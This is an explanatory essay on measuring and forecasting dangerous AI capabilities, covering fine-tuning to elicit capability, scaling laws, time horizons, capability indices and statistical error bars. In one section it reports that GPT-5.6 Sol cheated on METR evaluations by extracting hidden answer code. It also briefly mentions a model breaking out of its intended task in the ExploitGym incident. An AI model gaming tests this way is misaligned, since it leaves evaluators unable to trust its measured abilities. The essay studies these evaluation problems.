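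They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas.

The extra training improved gpt-oss mainly in biology, and the specially trained model remained below o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier. Their study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached High in either area.

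This approach makes the most sense for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, while it can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself. If a model still fails after a serious attempt to raise its capability, that is also much better evidence for ruling out a danger than failure after a few prompts. OpenAI kept the specially trained versions internal and published only a general description of how it had made them.

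An obvious objection is that the developer deliberately makes a more dangerous model than the one it plans to release. With gpt-oss, the result was weaker than a model OpenAI already had, so the added danger was probably small. But a developer only learns this after the training. As a model gets closer to a threshold, the test becomes more useful but also more likely to create the capability the developer fears. After the ExploitGym incident a year later, developers can't assume they can contain such a model.

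The study may also have fallen short of the most the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were fairly basic, and that someone might gain more by restoring the hazardous knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Although OpenAI pushed the model hard, most of the tests were harmless proxies for important steps, and the company did not observe the model performing the complete dangerous task.

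The comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, which is the cautious way to err when judging how much risk its release would add. But the comparison doesn't show that the open-weight models already available were safe.

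The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. It ranks the two models but doesn't show how far either is from the threshold. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may have been close to the threshold. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical even if each adds only a little, so they think developers should consider absolute risk as well.

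I think the study is good evidence that gpt-oss was below High with the methods of August 2025. It is weaker evidence about what people can do with the same weights today, because tools and training methods keep improving.

### Carrying a gap from one task to another

Evaluators can safely try everything on a harmless task, but it isn't clear how to use the gap they measure there to adjust a cautious score on a more dangerous task. Suppose better elicitation raises a score from 40% to 50% on the harmless task, and the model scored 20% on the dangerous one. Adding ten percentage points gives 30%, increasing the score by the same proportion gives 25%, and increasing the odds of success by the same proportion gives about 27%. If the model scored zero on the dangerous task, the two proportional methods would still give zero, however large the gap was on the harmless one.

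The published measurements don't favour any of these methods, and show that gaps vary a great deal between tasks. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, combining cleaner training data with majority voting over many answers improved results on two mathematics benchmarks as much as a more than 2,000-fold increase in training compute would. On two broader science and engineering benchmarks, the lower bound was only 6-fold. Training a model to follow instructions improved that skill as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but brought no gain on many other language tests. These figures are rough, but their imprecision can't account for differences this large.

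Newer results are similar but less extreme. In *Beyond Success Rate*, a larger budget raised scores on the hacking challenges but not reliably on the defensive tasks, although both are security work. Wallace and colleagues found that extra training helped more in biology than in cybersecurity. An evaluator who had measured the gap in one area would have estimated it poorly in the other.

Models tend to refuse less often on the tasks that are safest to test. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested refused no questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, 23% of the samples in a test of evading DNA screening, and most attempts at several tasks in a protein design workflow. Its virology score therefore could not have shown how much refusals were lowering its other scores.

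Developers try to elicit the model's best performance on the closest proxy they consider safe, and then use judgement to cover the rest. They don't generally publish the gap found on harmless tasks and add it to a dangerous-task score. Their approach still assumes that the effort that works on the proxy would work about as well on the real task. For example, a public hacking challenge may come with well-tested tools, while an attacker's target may need tools that nobody has yet built for a model.

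The Frontier Model Forum says that if a new model is only a small improvement, developers may be able to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from better elicitation. For a larger jump in capability, it recommends more extensive experiments. Applying a gap measured on an earlier model to a new one is more reasonable than applying a gap measured on a harmless task to a dangerous one, because the tests can stay the same and only the model changes.

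Even so, a gap measured on an older model may be too small for a new one. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning typically helped larger models more, and that some techniques worked only once a model was large enough. The Decoder reports that the newest models in the AI Security Institute's study reached higher scores with budgets above 100 million tokens. If an evaluator measures the gap on a model that makes poor use of a large budget, the estimate will be too low for a successor that uses it well. Frameworks can include a safety margin for this, but evaluators can't simply copy its size from the previous model's test.

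## Extrapolating from earlier and smaller models

A developer that knows how its earlier models scored can estimate what the next one will do before testing it, and sometimes before training it. These forecasts take few resources and don't require the model to demonstrate the dangerous capability. They extend a pattern from small training runs to large ones, from past releases to the next, or from a few thousand queries to the millions that a public model receives.

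A forecast from small training runs assumes that the developer changes the scale of training and little else. A forecast from past releases allows for new training methods but assumes they will keep arriving at about the same pace. A forecast from a few queries concerns a single model and assumes that later users' queries will be similar to those in the test.

### From small training runs to large ones

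A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The usual measure of performance is the training loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token of text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten shrinks the middle term to about 46% of its former size.

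Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to predict the result of a much larger one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Partly because of regularities like this, some developers have timed their safety tests by growth in training compute.

No capability threshold is defined by training loss, so a forecaster also has to convert the loss into a score on some task. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes doing this in two steps. Meta first predicted how much probability a larger model would give to the correct answers on a benchmark, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that into the percentage of questions it would get right. On a set of science questions, the forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute and only slightly underestimated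 the final model's score.

The S-shaped curve can only be fitted to models that sometimes succeed, and small models score zero on most tasks that would worry an evaluator. The trend can also reverse. The GPT-4 report mentions a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it happened to turn out. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this test, but GPT-4 did very well, so a forecast from those earlier models would have got the direction wrong.

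Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to fit scaling laws without training any models. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that a few underlying factors accounted for nearly all the variation. They then used two relationships:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} \approx \sigma(w \cdot S_m + b)$$

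$S_m$ is the general ability of model $m$, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The values $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each developer's family of models, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second relationship is the same for all families, so researchers can pool models from many companies. Ruan and colleagues could use weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

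This method suits outside evaluators better because companies rarely publish their training compute but nearly always publish benchmark scores. It assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and performance on agentic tasks stays the same. A new training method that improved agentic performance much more than benchmark scores would change that relationship, and developers have since used a lot of reinforcement learning to train models on agentic tasks. The fits from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current models unless someone re-estimates them.

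### Whether abilities appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. If dangerous abilities behave this way, tests on smaller models will give no warning of them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates most of the jumps. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its score is $p^{20}$. As $p$ rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the score goes from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the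 claimed jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, one of which was all-or-nothing. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the gains became smooth.

The scoring rule doesn't seem to fully explain why some abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. On multiple-choice tests, whether a model picks the right answer depends partly on how it spreads the remaining probability over the wrong ones, which is hard to predict from scale.

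For a dangerous capability, the all-or-nothing score may well be the right one, because an attack program with one wrong line may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore no reason to think sudden danger is less likely. But it does give evaluators something to watch in advance, if they can find a partial measure that rises early and work out what level of it corresponds to complete success.

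### Time horizons

Most forecasts about frontier models now extend a line through past releases. The best-known line comes from METR. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve for each model:

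$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability of success is 50%. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter than $h$, often by a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

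A model with a 12-hour horizon may not be able to work alone for 12 hours, and its chance of success can vary from one 12-hour task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so METR describes progress by how long the horizon takes to double. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced or revised many of its tasks and recalculated the trend:

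| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old estimates for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Estimated growth is faster when the trend is measured from a later date. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. Revising the task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

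In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

If the horizon is now $h$, the target is $H$ and the doubling time is $T$, the projected wait until models reach the target is $T \times \log_2(H/h)$. Going from 10 hours to 160 hours takes four doublings, which is 28 months at the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025, 16 months if each doubling takes four months, and a little over 14 months if each takes 3.6. A developer planning its safeguards would have over a year less to prepare under the fastest rate than under the slowest.

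The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of a curve that later levels off also looks exponential, so we can't tell from the data which curve will hold for the next four doublings.

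### How well anyone knows the horizon

The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Their confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the suite in use until November had only about 230 tasks, few of them long. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

In March, METR (2026) examined its own statistical choices and found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The fit can also behave oddly near the top of the range. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, and when METR changed those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks, so it dropped more steeply on long ones. Leaving out the public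 tasks cut the same model's horizon to just over seven hours, almost entirely because it had done so well on a few tasks about optimising AI systems.

Errors like these affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of tasks, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's, but a horizon of nearly 38 hours for Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure.

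A forecast of when a model will reach a given horizon depends on the trend's level as well as its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. That is tolerable for rough planning, but it is longer than the gap between many releases.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a problem with the slope. Fithian used data from 228 tasks and 26 models, and let the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly any harder for a model than one that takes a few minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, which had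 a horizon of about three and a half minutes, may have come from crossing this flat stretch. Current models are well past it, so it couldn't speed up their growth again.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what happens when the measurement itself breaks down. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

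| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the choice of how to score cheating can change the figure by the equivalent of more than 16 months of progress.

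None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats has not shown whether it can do the task. If it would have solved the task honestly when cheating was impossible, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Leaving the attempts out removes the results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For some threats, breaking out of the intended task is itself the skill to be measured, as the ExploitGym incident showed a month later.

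METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, citing other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably reasonable, but METR used the trend in place of a measurement that should have tested the trend. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been far above the trend, the argument from the trend could not have revealed it.

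METR had used the trend more directly the year before. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, called that an "on-trend improvement" and judged the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5. In that case METR had a usable measurement, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, so it could check that the new model was close to the trend.

### Capability indices

A time horizon comes from one set of tasks. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single score, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, borrows a technique from educational testing, where students sit exams of different difficulty. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

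$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of the model, $D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The calculation estimates all of these together. Once a benchmark saturates, harder ones take over, and the overlap between them keeps the scale connected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it both for simple forecasts and for spotting a sudden acceleration.

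Three developers have their own indices. Anthropic has the AECI, its version of the ECI. OpenAI has the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, which Mowshowitz lists among the topics of the GPT-6.2 system card. Google DeepMind tracks an internal index. A company can include unreleased models and private tests in its index and see a change before outsiders could, but they can't check the result.

The units have no natural meaning. A model that scores 10 points higher should do better on benchmarks generally, by an amount that depends on the formula. A 10-point rise does not mean that the model is 10% more capable, and rises from 140 to 150 and from 150 to 160 are equal improvements only under that formula.

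### Reading a bend in the slope

To test whether progress has accelerated, analysts plot the best models' scores against their release dates and check whether two straight lines, joined at some date, fit better than one. If so, the ratio of the slopes measures the acceleration. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI found that the ECI of frontier models rose by about 8.2 points a year before early 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, so the rate of progress on this scale nearly doubled. Epoch AI also looks for acceleration in METR's time horizons and in a combined index of mathematics tests. Agreement between the series is somewhat reassuring, but they cover many of the same models and similar kinds of checkable problems, so they could share the same distortions.

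Closing a 31-point gap to a given level would take two years at the later rate and nearly four at the earlier one, so a forecaster who misses the acceleration would predict the date nearly two years too late.

The AECI trend has changed slope again, with scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and interviews. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main figures. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising.

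In this rare case, an index bears almost directly on a capability threshold, because one of Anthropic's conditions for automated research is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due to automation. METR estimated that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is twice as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

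That looks very close to the threshold, but we can't tell from the estimate which side of it Anthropic is on, because the range of results includes both a slight acceleration and nearly a tripling. METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. Models may have improved more on the benchmarks than on the broader work they represent. Anthropic's earlier progress was also comparatively slow, which makes a later speed-up look larger as a ratio. Readers can't judge much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

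Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's own index had risen at a steady rate and that the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. By contrast, METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the bend at Anthropic. In any case, one model above the trend is weak evidence of a new slope, since the next model may fall back to the old trend.

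### From a few queries to many

A developer may test a model on several thousand dangerous requests, see no harmful answers, and then release it to people who send it billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a model's behavior at the scale of deployment from its results in much smaller tests.

For each query, the researchers estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Even a tiny probability can be measured. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for the model to give it. Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability. The risk comes from the few with the highest values, and a larger set of queries will usually contain one with an even higher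 value.

Jones and colleagues converted each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given $\psi$ fell roughly in a straight line. The score of the worst query in a set of $n$ should therefore rise in a straight line with $\log n$:

$$\psi_n \approx \frac{b + \log n}{a}$$

Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from a small test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in 100 tries. Under this formula, the worst of 10,000 queries would produce it about one time in ten, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in three, though a developer that stopped at 100 queries would have seen almost no sign of it.

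Tests of the method compared forecasts from small sets of queries with results from sets up to a thousand times as large. The behaviours included help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a developer that would otherwise report zero can still learn a lot from such an estimate.

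The forecast's weak point is its assumption that future queries are drawn at random from the same set as the test queries. An attacker who refines a request after every refusal violates that assumption. The forecast also covers only what the model would already do for some query, so it measures how hard someone would have to look for that query and can't predict what a more capable successor could do.

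OpenAI forecasts more ordinary failures by simulating a release. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the final reply in each. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its policy on harassment. To check the simulation, OpenAI regenerated GPT-5.5's own replies and compared the results with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer failures. They were far more accurate than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, but the problem was easier because it concerned average rates among ordinary users and the check didn't involve a new model. OpenAI could not compare its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release because it had changed the method in between.

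### The record of past forecasts

Most forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had already reached 94% by September.

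In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making too low a forecast despite using METR's trend carefully. On 14 January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate in case growth had sped up. By early March the forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now a working week, it is around the top of Cotra's range. This comparison is approximate because METR has changed its tasks since January.

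Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the extrapolations have been far too fast, at least for real work. Naam compared the horizons at 80% reliability that forecasters had inferred from the ECI with data OpenAI and Google have published on the tasks their models complete inside the companies. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, while the internal figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

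Some of this gap may come from flaws in the comparison. Naam considers the objections that the ECI is a poor basis for inferring horizons, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a great deal, because no model could reach 80% reliability if more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. Such problems are unlikely to explain a factor of 33, though, and METR has also found that its agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when software checks the result.

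Todd and Naam can both be right, because models have improved at checkable problems faster than nearly anyone forecast, but that progress has carried over only partly to messier work. METR's November update fits this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, even as the main trend continued.

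### From a general trend to a named threshold

Horizon and ECI measure general ability rather than a specific dangerous capability. To predict when a model will reach a dangerous-capability threshold, a forecaster must therefore also estimate what level of general ability corresponds to it, such as a horizon of 160 hours or an ECI of 180. This estimate is usually much less certain than the trend.

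Suppose a model now has a horizon of 10 hours, horizons double every four months, and a specialist guesses that a threshold corresponds to 160 hours. The forecast is that the model will reach the threshold in 16 months. If the specialist can only say that the figure is between 40 and 640 hours, the forecast widens to 8 to 24 months, even if the trend holds exactly.

General and specific abilities can also diverge. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Someone worried about attacks on software might care more about the software engineering ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement, showed no such jump on SecureBio's biology tests.

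A small change in the index can also accompany a large change near a threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about three months of progress at the pace Epoch AI found after early 2024. On an ECI chart, it would have looked like a good new model, roughly on trend. But results on the UK's Zero Energy network went from no completed attacks with Sol to success in every completed run with Astra.

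Extrapolating a trend in the relevant skill itself avoids some of these difficulties, and one such forecast by OpenAI soon came true. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), the company reported that its models' success rate on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that area.

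The forecast probably succeeded largely because it covered only a few months and relied on tests of hacking. It is only one case, and OpenAI both made the forecast and judged the result. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. The forecast therefore correctly predicted OpenAI's own decision, which was based partly on the same rising scores.

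## Statistical error and expert judgement

Forecasts like OpenAI's start from test scores, and evaluators can be wrong about a score in two ways. The score may be imprecise, because a rerun or a different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different number. Evaluators may also misjudge how the score relates to the capability threshold, because a model can do well on a test without being able to cause the harm.

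Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains an example of both statistical error and expert judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of AI research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of projects by Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic treated a score below 0.6 as evidence that a model could not match an entry-level researcher, so Opus 4.6's score, just above the threshold, did not provide that evidence. Running more tasks would show whether the model's true score is above 0.6. But the person who designed the tests chose the 0.6 threshold by judgement, and more tasks would not show whether it should have been 0.5 or 0.8.

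Standard confidence intervals are calculated only from the scores, so they measure the precision of a score but not its relevance to the threshold. A score can therefore have a narrow interval even when the danger is very uncertain.

### The margin of error on a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The average score on the sample is an estimate of the average on the whole set, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ pass-or-fail tasks,

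$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

Suppose a model passes 10 of 20 tasks. The standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 72%. Halving that 22-point margin takes four times as many tasks, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385 tasks. Running that many is easy with multiple-choice questions but very expensive with cyberattacks that take many hours each.

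The formula breaks down when a model fails every time. With $p = 0$ the standard error is zero, as if 20 failures proved that the model could never succeed. A better method is to find the highest true success rate that would still produce 20 failures in a row 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

If a model fails all 20 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 14%. Someone with five independent tries at that rate would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. An evaluator would need 299 consecutive failures to lower the bound to 1%.

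A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each success rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, 20 failures give an upper bound of 13%, close to the figure above. Another common prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the bound to about 9%. With 10 successes in 20 attempts, the two priors give nearly the same result.

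An evaluator could also build the prior from earlier models. Counting 100 failures by a predecessor as if the new model had made them would cut the bound from 13% to about 2.4%. But this assumes the new model resembles the old one, which is what the test is supposed to check. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK's Zero Energy network, so a prior of this kind would have made success by GPT-6 Astra look very unlikely, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

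### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The simple formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller handles this with a clustered standard error. For a large test, it is approximately

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

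The evaluator calculates $D_c$ by subtracting the test's average score from the model's score on each question in group $c$ and adding up the results. When a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, these differences add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. If the model always gets the questions in a group all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single question.

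On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the clustering of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error. The questions therefore gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones would have. Biology tests that ask many questions about the same laboratory procedure could have the same problem.

GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 attempts are strong evidence about what it can do on Zero Energy. But Zero Energy is only one network, so the sample size for well-defended networks in general is one, and another 100 runs on Zero Energy would not increase it.

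Miller separates the two sources of error in a formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

$\text{Var}(x)$ is how much the model's average score varies between questions, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is how much its scores on the same question vary on average, and $K is the number of times it answers each question. Increasing $K$ reduces only the contribution of $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ to the variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with answering each question once, answering twice cuts the variance by a third and answering six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds without new questions. The shortage of different long tasks is also the main reason METR's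 time-horizon intervals are wide.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is more capable than one they have already judged safe. If both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder for both models.

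Suppose an old model gets 60% of 400 questions right and a new one gets 65%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 5 points plus or minus 6.7, which could easily be noise. But suppose there are 40 questions that exactly one of the models gets right, and the new model is right on 30 of them. A paired calculation, which compares the models question by question, gives 5 points plus or minus 3.1, so the improvement is very probably real.

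Small differences between published scores are hard to interpret without this calculation. On a test of 300 questions, the difference between two models that score around 60% has an unpaired margin of about 8 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over its predecessor on the Virology Capabilities Test was well below that, at three points. Differences in long cyber exercises are even less certain. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the April version in three. A rough 95% interval on that 30-point gain runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 72.

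Miller also advises evaluators to check in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the difference they care about. This matters when a safety decision relies on two models being similar. With too few questions, a considerably more dangerous new model may show no statistically significant difference from the old one, and the developer may wrongly keep the old safeguards.

### When a model passes everything

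If a model passes every task, the calculation for zero successes can be reversed to give a lower bound on its success rate. At 95% confidence, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above about 76%, based on 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is above about 78%, based on 12. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, because a model that could barely manage the network reliably would score the same as one that could defeat far stronger defences.

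A capability index can reduce this problem by including harder benchmarks, if they exist. Anthropic found few at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's score on the company's index had large error bars. To calculate them, Anthropic estimated the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results.

Recalculating the score on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks shows how much it depends on which benchmarks the company happened to include, but not whether the whole collection represents the work that matters for a threshold. The resulting range may also be too narrow, because any two selections share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the range is about half as wide as a standard confidence interval unless the analyst corrects for the overlap.

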